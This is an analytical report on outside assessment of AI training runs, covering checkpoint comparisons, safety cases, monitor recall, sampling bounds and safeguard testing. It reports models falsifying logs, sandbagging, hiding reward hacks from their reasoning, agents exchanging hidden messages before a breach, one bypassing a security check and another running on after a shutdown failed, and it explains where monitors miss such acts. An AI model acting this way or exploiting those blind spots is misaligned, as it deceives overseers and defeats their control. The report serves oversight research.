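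These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would have behaved. The results also come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Retraining a model on fake documents may change more than the intended belief, and the researchers had to adjust the method substantially before it worked reliably. If the method found nothing in a new model, it would be hard to know whether the model was sound or the documents were poor.

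The method passed two checks. In the first, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The second check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. In gpt-oss-120b, reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one feature of coding style. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

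### When the visible signs disappear

Much of this evidence depends on models writing out their reasoning. OpenAI compared the last checkpoint from o3's capability training with the released o3, which had also gone through safety training, and got different results in three tests.

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | No figure given |
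| Sandbagging | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Someone who ran Log Falsification only on the released model would find that it almost never falsified the records and rarely mentioned oversight. They would probably conclude that the model was honest and that awareness of the test had little effect on its behavior. They would learn from the earlier checkpoint that the model falsified records almost every time before its safety training, though it was strongly encouraged to do so.

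Safety training may have made the model honest, or it may have taught the model to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account. OpenAI could not yet tell which. An assessor with access to the earlier checkpoint couldn't tell either, but would have a reason to investigate and could start with what OpenAI trained the model on between that checkpoint and the finished model.

Google has published evidence that training can hide misbehaviour in this way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

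During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that point to reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. That fall is much smaller than 61 per cent, perhaps because the model also used fewer such words for each hack it did mention.

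An assessor with only the final model who searched its reasoning for talk of hacking would find little, and might conclude that the model seldom cheated. Checking the solutions themselves could reveal the silent hacks, but the assessor still would not know that the silent share had been 11.2 per cent earlier in training, or that a misapplied penalty had probably caused the change.

The training record contains both facts. It also shows that in a similar run, after Google hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty was responsible. But Google analysed a small existing run that had not contributed to any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to its large models.

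The same ambiguity came up in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release, mentioned being in a test less often than GPT-5.5 had. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the model might be less aware of tests, or that its awareness might have become less visible. Forkast concluded that the awareness had become less visible, because GPT-5.6 reasoned more about its grading criteria than GPT-5.5 did. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since a model can think about how a task is graded without suspecting that its alignment is being tested.

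At least one model, though, can be aware of a grader without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. This argument is uncomfortable because it lets both good and bad results count against a model. It is reasonable only if some other evidence could reassure METR, such as a record showing that the company had not trained away the signs of misbehavior. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training against the model's reasoning.

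### What comparing checkpoints can settle

Many kinds of behaviour in a mid-training checkpoint don't matter if they are gone by the end of training, because nobody will ever use the checkpoint itself. The appendix to *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a checkpoint that often used slurs. This no longer matters if tests show that the final model doesn't use them.

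The objection is weaker for behaviour that a finished model could hide. The same appendix gives several reasons why signs of scheming might fade during training even if the scheming did not. A model caught misbehaving may learn to be more careful about when it misbehaves. If training penalises length, the model may stop spelling out a strategy it uses all the time. Training it to be polite and harmless may make its reasoning sound milder.

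The developer may also help the signs fade if staff who find alarming reasoning add training examples with nicer reasoning. Doing this once can be sensible, but doing it repeatedly comes close to penalising the reasoning directly, which Google did by accident.

The appendix gives a chance of somewhat more than 50 per cent that scheming would be detectable at some point in training but much harder to detect at the end. This estimate is a disputable judgement. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so nobody knows for certain how to test for one. In one test out of three, OpenAI's figures for o3 fit the idea that signs fade during training. In the other two, metagaming persisted or increased, and tests of the final model could find it.

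A worrying checkpoint is therefore a reason to investigate, but not yet a finding about the released model. Comparing two checkpoints shows that behaviour changed, but there may be a lot of training between them, and any of it could be the cause. Apollo suggests choosing two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and examining only the training data used between them.

If a checkpoint games an artificial test, rollouts would show whether it had earned rewards for similar conduct in training, which tests on the checkpoint cannot show. Apollo also wants companies to log their own interventions and what prompted each one, which would let an assessor see how often staff had trained away alarming reasoning.

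Some problems may be visible only in the training data. A developer could train a model to secretly serve one customer's interests, or to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password. Someone testing the finished model would have to guess what triggers the behavior, but the training examples would probably contain the trigger.

An automated search of such records can also underrate kinds of misbehaviour it was not told to look for. OpenAI removed some kinds of misbehaviour from the instructions for the monitor that checks internal use of its models, then tested the monitor on them. The monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95 per cent at least the next rating down. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated serious, so they could have missed many cases of a new kind. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was developing further stages to bring unusual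 cases with lower ratings to their attention.

Despite these limits, comparing checkpoints removes some measurement errors that remain when testing a single model. If the fake documents in the study by Højmark and colleagues made the grader sound more convincing than OpenAI's leadership, that would distort the result for any one checkpoint. But it would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that received the same documents.

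Saved checkpoints also let researchers apply tests that did not exist during training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark came later. With saved checkpoints, Google could now find out when in training this ability appeared.

### Whether outsiders need to do it

Company staff can make these comparisons themselves, and they have. Google analysed its own run, OpenAI published the study of metagaming, and Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in its own models. All three companies were willing to publish unflattering results.

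Apollo's reply is partly about incentives. It has the impression that the teams working on a model's alignment during development are rushed, and it argues that they have little commercial reason to look for a problem that doesn't make the product worse. Apollo has a stake in this, but the published studies can't refute its argument, because outsiders don't know what the companies looked for but didn't report, or what they never looked for.

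The stronger part of the reply is that an independent assessor would help even if it found nothing the company's staff had missed. Suppose a company states that no checkpoint gamed its training to pursue a goal of its own. The evidence would be private rollouts and data, so the public could only take the staff's word for it, however careful they had been. An independent assessor could examine that material and report its conclusion without publishing the company's secrets.

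Much of this evidence came from cooperation under narrower terms, so it is also fair to ask why assessors should get deeper access. OpenAI and Apollo did the anti-scheming and reward-seeking studies together, and an OpenAI researcher did most of the training and supporting work for the reward-seeking study. For the GPT-5.5 test, Apollo needed the model and its reasoning traces but no training records. Joint research like this can evidently show how training affects behaviour, and Apollo itself recommends using old training runs to develop methods, partly because they contain fewer valuable secrets.

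OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The study of metagaming in its training appeared 11 months later and the one on reward-seeking 15 months later, both too late to affect the decision to release it. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in time to inform its release, but without the training history that might have helped explain the model's awareness of the test. An assessor with access to checkpoints and training records during the run could in principle have that history in time to affect the release decision. Apollo doesn't expect this work to delay releases, because it would proceed alongside training.

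Outside assessment during training need not start with full access. In the least intrusive arrangement Apollo proposes, the assessor sends the company a fixed set of tests, and the company runs them on its checkpoints and returns the rollouts. The assessor never sees the training data and can't follow up on a strange result without asking the company to run more tests. Apollo thinks developers could start this right away.

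## Safety claims and safety cases

Checkpoints and rollouts help assessors only if they know what they are trying to establish. OpenAI said in September that assessors should test the company's own claims about its models' safety.

Constantin reports that Ahmad's document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. The company should state which risks and conditions the claim covers, what it assumes and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. The company also has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and any remaining risk.

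A safety claim has to be specific enough that an observation could contradict it, which "The model is safe" is not. "The model in this training run cannot reach the live internet" qualifies because an assessor can go into the sandbox and try. OpenAI's safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September relied on that claim and, in case it failed, on a second claim about detection. Neither claim covered the automatic shutdown, which failed. An assessor therefore has to check the argument as well as the claims, by asking what could still go wrong if one claim failed and the rest held.

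### Scores, system cards and thresholds

A test score can be evidence for a safety claim, but the claim can be false even if the score is accurate. After its training against covert actions, o3 took them at a rate of 0.4 per cent in tests. Suppose OpenAI used that figure to claim that o3 acts covertly in fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks its staff give it. OpenAI would have to assume that o3 behaves the same way at work as it does in tests, and evaluation awareness makes that assumption doubtful.

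A system card reports many scores, but readers often have to work out for themselves what the scores mean together. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. This is reassuring only if the comparison models were safe enough. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to argue that they were, or show directly that GPT-5.6 Sol's risk was acceptable.

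A risk threshold, such as "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a level, chosen in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A safety case is the argument that those safeguards are good enough. A threshold can be too high or too low, but it can't be false, so an assessor can't test it the way they would test a claim.

### Where safety cases come from

Aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI companies did, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear plant must write the safety case, and the regulator can withhold permission if it finds the argument unconvincing. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company, which knows the plant best and also has the most to gain from running it.

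Researchers led by Apollo applied the method to scheming in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). They sketched a safety case in a notation that links each claim to its supporting argument and evidence, and gave examples of tests for the abilities a model would need to scheme.

The simplest case of this kind is that the model isn't capable enough to scheme. Google DeepMind made this argument about its then-latest Gemini models in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. Its researchers tested whether a model could work out and use facts about its own deployment, and whether it could reason its way around oversight. They argued that a model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully in deployment.

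The argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm stops working as models improve. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could hardly argue that its strongest models were unable to get around oversight. It has to argue that they don't try, or that someone would notice and stop them, and both claims are harder to establish.

OpenAI's definition is also broader than the usual one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's definition refers to the risks of an activity, so a training run can have a safety case even if nobody intends to release the model. Nobody intended to release the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, for example.

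### The guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI's early guidelines set out what it wants developers to document before they continue any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because, it says, new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. An engineer who tests an aircraft part until it breaks can expect the next one off the production line to behave in much the same way, but another month of RL may give a model abilities that nobody has tested.

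卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. They have three parts.

The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools review the training data and adjust the graders. Agents look for flawed RL tasks that a model could reward hack, and repair them. The company also tracks metagaming.
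- **Containment.** The company secures both the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it, in several layers, and keeps attacking them itself to find weaknesses. It stores the records of agents' activity in RL, evaluation and internal deployment in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors should have high recall, which means that they catch most of the real cases, for known kinds of misbehaviour. High-priority alerts have a deadline. If nobody acknowledges one in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

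An assessor can test most of this. To measure recall, for instance, the assessor can stage 100 cases of a known kind of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor reports. But this test covers only known kinds, so it would probably have left out the agents' message board.

Once a safety case is ready, a staff member who did not prepare it writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company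 should immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

A regulator makes the decision in the nuclear example, but here it is made by executives of the company that wants the run to continue, and at least one of them may be responsible for the run. The individual veto partly compensates for this, because an outnumbered head of safety can still stop a run. The guidelines also give internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, access to the documentation, and call for auditors to have enough access to check that a case is valid. Transluce has permission to review safety case documentation in its pilot, so at least one outside organisation should see some of it.

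The third part covers serious incidents of misalignment. Researchers should look for the cause in the model's training, for example with ablation tests, or by running the model again from the same point to see how often it repeats the behavior. Staff get regular updates and can apply for the raw records. The company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings and improvements when the investigation ends.

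OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Companies use models to write training data and grade other models, so a fault in one can spread to its successors and remain there even if the company stops the original training run.

OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them within weeks.

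### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded assessors should organise their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. A day later, on 1 October, it applied this to subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the means its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue frontier development safely:

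1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, its developers would detect it.

An assessor would test the claim about training against the rollouts and their scores. Many RL methods compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen whatever the model did in the higher-scoring ones. The assessor would therefore look for attempts in which the model subverted oversight, for example by disabling a monitor, and compare their scores with those of other attempts at the same task. If the subversive attempts scored higher, training rewarded subversion and the claim is false. If they consistently scored lower, the claim gains support. Finding no such attempts is weaker support, because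 the search may have missed them.

OpenAI has already found that training rewarded some of the probing and unauthorised communication that came before the Hugging Face breach. Network limits are fairly clearly a means of control, so the claim looks false for those runs unless OpenAI and Apollo define subversion too narrowly to include getting round a network limit. An assessor should settle that definition before looking at any rollouts.

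Before relying on a clean test result, an assessor needs some reason to think the tests are strong. One way to check is to run them on a model that researchers have trained to subvert its developers. A clean result for the real model means little unless the tests expose this one, and even then it is good evidence only if the real model didn't recognise the tests. One convincing act of subversion by the real model would count heavily against the safety claim, once the assessor had ruled out that the model had misunderstood its instructions.

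**Internal deployment.** A single confirmed attempt is enough to refute this claim. OpenAI's long-horizon model may have made such an attempt when it bypassed a security check, although it announced that it was doing so and Apollo is mainly concerned with covert behaviour. Supporting the claim is much harder, because OpenAI would have to account for everything its models did inside the company, and it relies on its monitors to do that.

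monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, break this dependence down into further claims. One is that monitors cover every setting in which staff and internal systems use a model. An assessor could check that against a list of those settings. Another is that the monitors would detect a model acting outside its developers' control, which an assessor could test by staging attempts among ordinary sessions. The developer also has to be able to trust the monitors, which it often builds from its own models. A monitor that shares the faults of the model it watches could let the same things pass. Coverage comes first, because even a good monitor is useless where it isn't running, as in July's breach.

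**Detectability.** An assessor could give models tasks that require a hidden plan and count how often a reader of their reasoning notices the plan. A high rate would support the claim that developers would detect subversive reasoning. Finding that models carry out such plans without writing anything suspicious would refute it. Proof that training had penalised suspicious reasoning, as Google's training accidentally did, might also refute it. A good result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that the written reasoning of the company's Astra-class models had become harder for people to monitor. Korbak had worked on finding the cause.

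Much of the evidence for the other items on Apollo's list depends on detectability. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, test results and monitoring records that show no problems are much weaker evidence. An assessor might sensibly start with detectability, though Apollo's pilot with OpenAI will report on training first.

OpenAI's version of the list is slightly weaker. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's November wording, in which strong tests "do not elicit subversion" and the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable". The first claim describes test results, whereas Apollo's original drew a conclusion about the model's tendencies. The second could be true even if nobody was checking for such reasoning. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the areas of work in much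 the same way as OpenAI, so Apollo seems to have accepted the narrower questions for the pilot. These are more realistic for a first attempt, but favourable answers would not establish what Apollo said a developer needs to know.

### What a clean sample can establish

No assessor can read every rollout, so part of the evidence for these claims will come from samples. In a hypothetical example, an assessor reads 30,000 rollouts picked at random from a training run's 10 million and finds no case of some forbidden act, such as disabling a monitor. The assessor still has to estimate how common the act could be across all 10 million.

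If a share *p* of all rollouts contain the act, the chance that *n* random rollouts contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

By convention, the assessor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

For 30,000 rollouts this is 1 in 10,000, so the sample can't rule out about 1,000 cases among the 10 million, though the true number may well be zero.

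This assumes the assessor recognises every case. If they spot only a share *s* of the cases, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). An assessor who spots half can rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000, or about 2,000 cases.

| Random rollouts read, with no case found | Cases still possible among 10 million, if the reader spots every case | If the reader spots half |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 10,000 | about 20,000 |
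| 30,000 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 300,000 | about 100 | about 200 |

A thousand undetected cases could matter a great deal, since about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 of the 10 million rollouts contained similar behaviour, a random sample of 30,000 would include about two of them on average, and would include none about 12 per cent of the time. A reader who spots half the cases would find nothing about 35 per cent of the time.

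The calculation is valid only if every rollout had the same chance of selection. If OpenAI chose the 30,000, or if they all came from one week, the bound doesn't apply to the whole run. Misbehaviour tends to cluster in particular tasks and periods. The agents' message board appeared in May, so an assessor who read only April's rollouts would have found no trace of it, however many they read. Assessors need to draw the sample themselves from a complete log, which is one reason OpenAI's guideline on unalterable records is useful.

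Random sampling is a poor way to find something very rare. Suppose only 100 of the 10 million rollouts contain the forbidden act. A random sample of 30,000 would miss all of them about three times in four. Suppose instead that the assessor uses a classifier to pick the 30,000 most suspicious rollouts, and that these include 60 of the 100. A reader who spots half of those cases would find about 30, and a single one would refute a claim that the act never happened.

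When a targeted search finds nothing, however, the assessor can't use the 3/n formula, because the rollouts weren't chosen at random. The act may be absent, or the classifier may be bad at recognising it. Planting known cases among the rollouts helps to measure how well the classifier recognises them, but only for misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. It makes sense to use a targeted search to look for counterexamples, then read a random sample of the rollouts it didn't flag to estimate how much it missed.

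### Looking for evidence that a system is safe

Safety engineers object to the whole method because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, made this argument in 2011 and thought engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example is from aviation. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. He also found that they had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

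An AI company could make the same mistake. The team that wants to continue a training run knows the most about it and is likely to supply most of the evidence. It may also cite the many earlier runs that ended without serious harm.

The usual reply is that someone else should challenge the argument. In 2025, OpenAI gave protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outside assessors. Its guidelines apply the same idea inside the company through a dissent report, which gives at least one person the job of finding fault.

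The person who writes a dissent report is still a colleague of the people they criticise. Around the beginning of October, soon after it published the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and how OpenAI handled them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, but if they are right, employees who write dissent reports may hold back.

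Outside assessors don't depend on OpenAI for their careers as its employees do, so their challenge should be worth more, but independence isn't enough. Haddon-Cave found that the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had supported the work without reading the reports. An assessor has to examine the underlying evidence and be willing to reject the case.

Another weakness of Apollo's method is that an assessor who tests only the developer's claims may overlook the same problems the developer does. Before May 2026, OpenAI would probably not have thought to claim that its agents weren't leaving one another messages, so nobody would have tested it. METR's agreement partly avoids this problem. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within the company's largest RL run and look for failures that existing tests and monitors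 may have missed.

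## The four areas OpenAI asked assessors to test

Two months before it announced those agreements, OpenAI published Ahmad's *Priorities and principles for effective third party assessments*, which sets out the company's view of what assessors should examine. Her four areas include independent review of safety cases and testing of the safeguards around a model. OpenAI also wants authorised testing of its agents under realistic operating conditions.

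Ahmad added seven principles for how the work should run. According to Constantin, one allows a company time to fix what assessors find before publication, and the company may ask for redactions. Ahmad also wrote that assessors should have enough access to "identify risks we may have missed". If OpenAI gives them that access, they can look beyond the company's own safety claims.

### Reviewing the safety cases

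The first area covers safety cases for training, evaluation, internal deployment and release to customers. OpenAI wants to know whether the evidence is sound, whether the team followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training methods reinforce deception, reward hacking or getting around restrictions.

The stage determines what counts as good evidence. The claim about halt orders comes from OpenAI, and the other claims in this table are hypothetical.

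| Stage | Claim | What an assessor would need | A finding against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Agents cannot alter the records that monitors read | The sandbox's settings and permission to test them | An agent's account can edit the records |
| Evaluation | The model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack | Full rollouts, the harness and the limits on time and attempts | The model succeeds with better tools or more time |
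| Internal deployment | A halt order stops a job's output within 35 seconds | Unannounced drills, with timings | Some jobs keep running for ten minutes |
| External deployment | Customers get the safeguards that the company tested | The versions and settings running in the product | The product uses an older filter |

Claims that a model can't do something need particular care. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an assessment should disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. An assessor can reasonably ask for the same details about OpenAI's internal tests.

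The resources can change the conclusion. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2 per cent of attempts, and the company concludes that it is practically incapable of the attack. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* at 0.02 and *k* at 100, the chance of the attack happening at least once is about 87 per cent. A company may run an agent on similar problems thousands of times, so a low score for one attempt is weak evidence that the attack won't happen.

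A sound safety case can also become wrong within a month, because the model gains abilities as training continues and engineers change its tools and sandbox. To check whether the team followed the conditions, an assessor would need to know which checkpoint each test used, what had changed since, and which exceptions managers had allowed. They would also need the times of alerts and pauses. They could compare these to find a failure like September's, when the model kept running after the automatic shutdown failed, without interpreting the model's behaviour.

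### Whether training rewards the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's question about rewards is harder to answer. An assessor would need rollouts, their scores and a way to identify which rollouts involved deception or hacking. Comparing the average score of those rollouts with the average for the rest wouldn't be enough, because a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, and scores on those tasks are low whatever it tries.

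In this invented example, a model makes 1,000 attempts at an easy task and 1,000 at a hard one. Each attempt either passes or fails.

| Task | Honest attempts | Honest attempts that passed | Attempts with a hack | Hacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 980 | 90% | 20 | 100% |
| Hard | 500 | 5% | 500 | 40% |
| Both | 1,480 | 61% | 520 | 42% |

Hacks passed more often than honest attempts on each task, but less often when the tasks were combined. The combined figures alone suggest that training discouraged hacking. But a training method that compares attempts at the same task would mostly strengthen hacking on the hard task, where 200 of the 225 passes were hacks.

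This is why an assessor needs scores for individual tasks, and impossible tasks deserve special attention. If a task can't be passed honestly, every pass either rewards a shortcut or results from a fault in the grader. Most of the tasks the agents discussed before the Hugging Face breach had never been solved by any model.

It would count against OpenAI if hacks consistently outscored honest attempts at the same tasks, especially if staff had known about those tasks and left them in the run. A finding that they didn't would be harder to trust, because the assessor's classifier may miss the same deception the grader missed, and the most successful deception would then be counted as honest. The assessor could roughly estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the high-scoring attempts classified as honest.

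### Testing the safeguards

For the second area, OpenAI wants assessors to test safeguards with grey-box access, which means knowing more about how the safeguards work than an ordinary user does but less than their builders do. Assessors would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. They would also test whether the safeguards prevent uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using the model, in cyberattack and biology.

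OpenAI had already given the UK's AI Security Institute this kind of access. In May 2025 the institute began testing the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, in work that was not tied to a single launch. OpenAI provided safeguard prototypes that it had not made public, "helpful-only" versions of models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. It also switched off some protections for the testing.

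A helpful-only model gives testers an idea of what the safeguards are holding back. With the policy, they can tell whether an answer got through by mistake or because OpenAI meant to allow it. By reading a monitor's reasoning, they may learn why it missed something. Switching off one protection lets them measure how much the others catch.

An assessor has to test the protections together as well as separately, because multiplying their failure rates works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in ten, and a separate filter misses one in ten. One request in a hundred gets past both if the failures are independent, but one in ten does if both fail on the same requests. A company that reported only the multiplied figure might be understating the failure rate tenfold.

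Measuring uplift takes people as well as models. One design would give a harmless task that needs similar skills to three groups of novices:

1. The first group uses ordinary sources, such as the internet.
2. The second also uses the model with its safeguards on.
3. The third uses a helpful-only version.

Suppose 10 per cent of the first group succeed, 14 per cent of the second and 40 per cent of the third. The unprotected model then gives an uplift of 30 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 26 of them. This would support a claim that the safeguards work well, but not that they prevent all uplift. If the second group instead reached 35 per cent, the result would count heavily against the company.

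With 50 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval around the remaining four-point uplift runs from about −9 to +17 points, so the trial couldn't distinguish perfect safeguards from fairly poor ones. A four-point difference would stand out from chance only with roughly 500 people in each group. Few assessors could afford a trial that large, which helps explain why OpenAI has relied on experts' opinions of what a novice could do.

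A safeguard can also do well in these tests by blocking almost everything. A filter that refused every question about biology would prevent uplift but make the model useless to a medical student, so assessors should record how often safeguards refuse legitimate requests. If the rate is high, the company will probably come under pressure to loosen the safeguards. If it does, the test results will no longer describe what customers are using.

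### Testing agents under realistic conditions

OpenAI asked for authorised testing, under realistic conditions, of how agents interact with access controls, sandboxing and detection. This fits best with the work on safeguards, since the assessor is testing protections. Unlike jailbreak tests, which assume a malicious user, these tests must consider that the agent itself may be the problem. The results would also be evidence for or against the safety cases for training and internal deployment.

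An assessor would need an environment with the permissions, tools and workload that agents have in ordinary use. Conditions have to be realistic partly because of evaluation awareness, meaning that models may recognize a test and behave differently. OpenAI researchers have studied the gap between how agents behave in safety evaluations and in production.

The staff should be working normally too. Suppose a monitor flags 95 per cent of the misbehaviour that an assessor stages, but it also produces so many false alarms that staff can open only a fifth of its alerts. If they choose which to open at random, a person sees

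0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

or 19 per cent of the staged cases. Sorting alerts by severity should improve on this, provided that the ratings are right, which OpenAI found they often weren't for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A report that gave only the 95 per cent would be accurate and rather misleading. One damaging finding would be an agent that gained access it should not have had, triggered an alert and finished its work before anyone opened it.

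The word "authorised" matters here, as an incident in a cybersecurity exercise shows. Irregular, an outside company that tests OpenAI's models, ran the exercise and told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July 2026. According to OpenAI, Irregular had instructed the models to find hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated environment, and had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one test, the invented target happened to have the same name as a real domain, so a model instructed to attack a fictional system could reach a real one.

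OpenAI can't give permission for tests on somebody else's computers. Before a test of this kind, somebody has to check which systems the agent can reach, preferably someone who didn't configure the test. The assessor also needs a way to stop the agent quickly. These precautions make the test slightly less realistic, but an assessor can keep the agent's ordinary tools and permissions while replacing the systems it might damage.

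### Questions about the company as a whole

An assessor who reviews safety cases can miss an activity that doesn't have one, and a missing safety case may be a more serious finding than a weak one. OpenAI's September guidelines focus on frontier RL runs, so they might not cover a smaller run or an experiment that nobody thought dangerous enough to document. An assessor would therefore need a list of everything the company is doing with its strongest models before deciding which safety cases to read.

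Apollo Research has argued that many risks come as much from a company's working practices and controls as from the model. The same model could be fairly safe in a company that stops work after a warning and dangerous in one that carries on. OpenAI's staff had the warnings before the Hugging Face breach, and the decision to resume testing was as much a part of the failure as the sandbox was.

METR took this wider view in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed companies rather than individual models and was designed to be repeated periodically. A company-wide assessment can detect risks that come from several models together, or from a change in how much work staff hand over to agents. Neither kind of risk would necessarily invalidate the safety case for any one model.

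Four days before OpenAI published Ahmad's document, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations asked for a similarly broad scope in an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called on companies to let assessors examine their training, deployment, oversight, operational and safeguard practices, as well as significant incidents of real-world harm.

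OpenAI has a separate framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, which it published with six initial reports. An assessor could compare those reports with the company's internal incident records to see whether it had left out anything serious, which the reports alone would not show.

Some questions about the company can become safety claims, though there is a reasonable case for a narrower scope. "OpenAI has a good safety culture" is too vague to test, and an assessor asked to judge the whole company may offer only impressions. But OpenAI could claim, for example, that every serious alert in the past three months reached someone with the power to stop the run. An assessor could test that against the alert logs, and one serious alert that never got beyond the on-call staff would refute it.

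*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research organisation GovAI published the day before OpenAI's document, recommends starting with at least three areas: monitoring of agents inside the company, security controls and permissions for those agents, and model alignment. The first two overlap closely with OpenAI's request for realistic testing. GovAI also wants assessment to be continuous, which would suit risks that change during a training run.

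Apollo Research's principles are narrower than OpenAI's areas in that they cover loss of control through scheming but not criminal misuse of models. Apollo is more concerned with whether the work will have any effect, and warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in development decisions.

Apollo's staffing illustrates the warning about resources. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, which comes to 3,840 hours if each works 160 hours a month. Reading a random sample of 30,000 rollouts at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, about two-thirds of the team's time, and long rollouts would take more than five minutes. Automated tools can do much of the reading, but someone has to check that they work properly.

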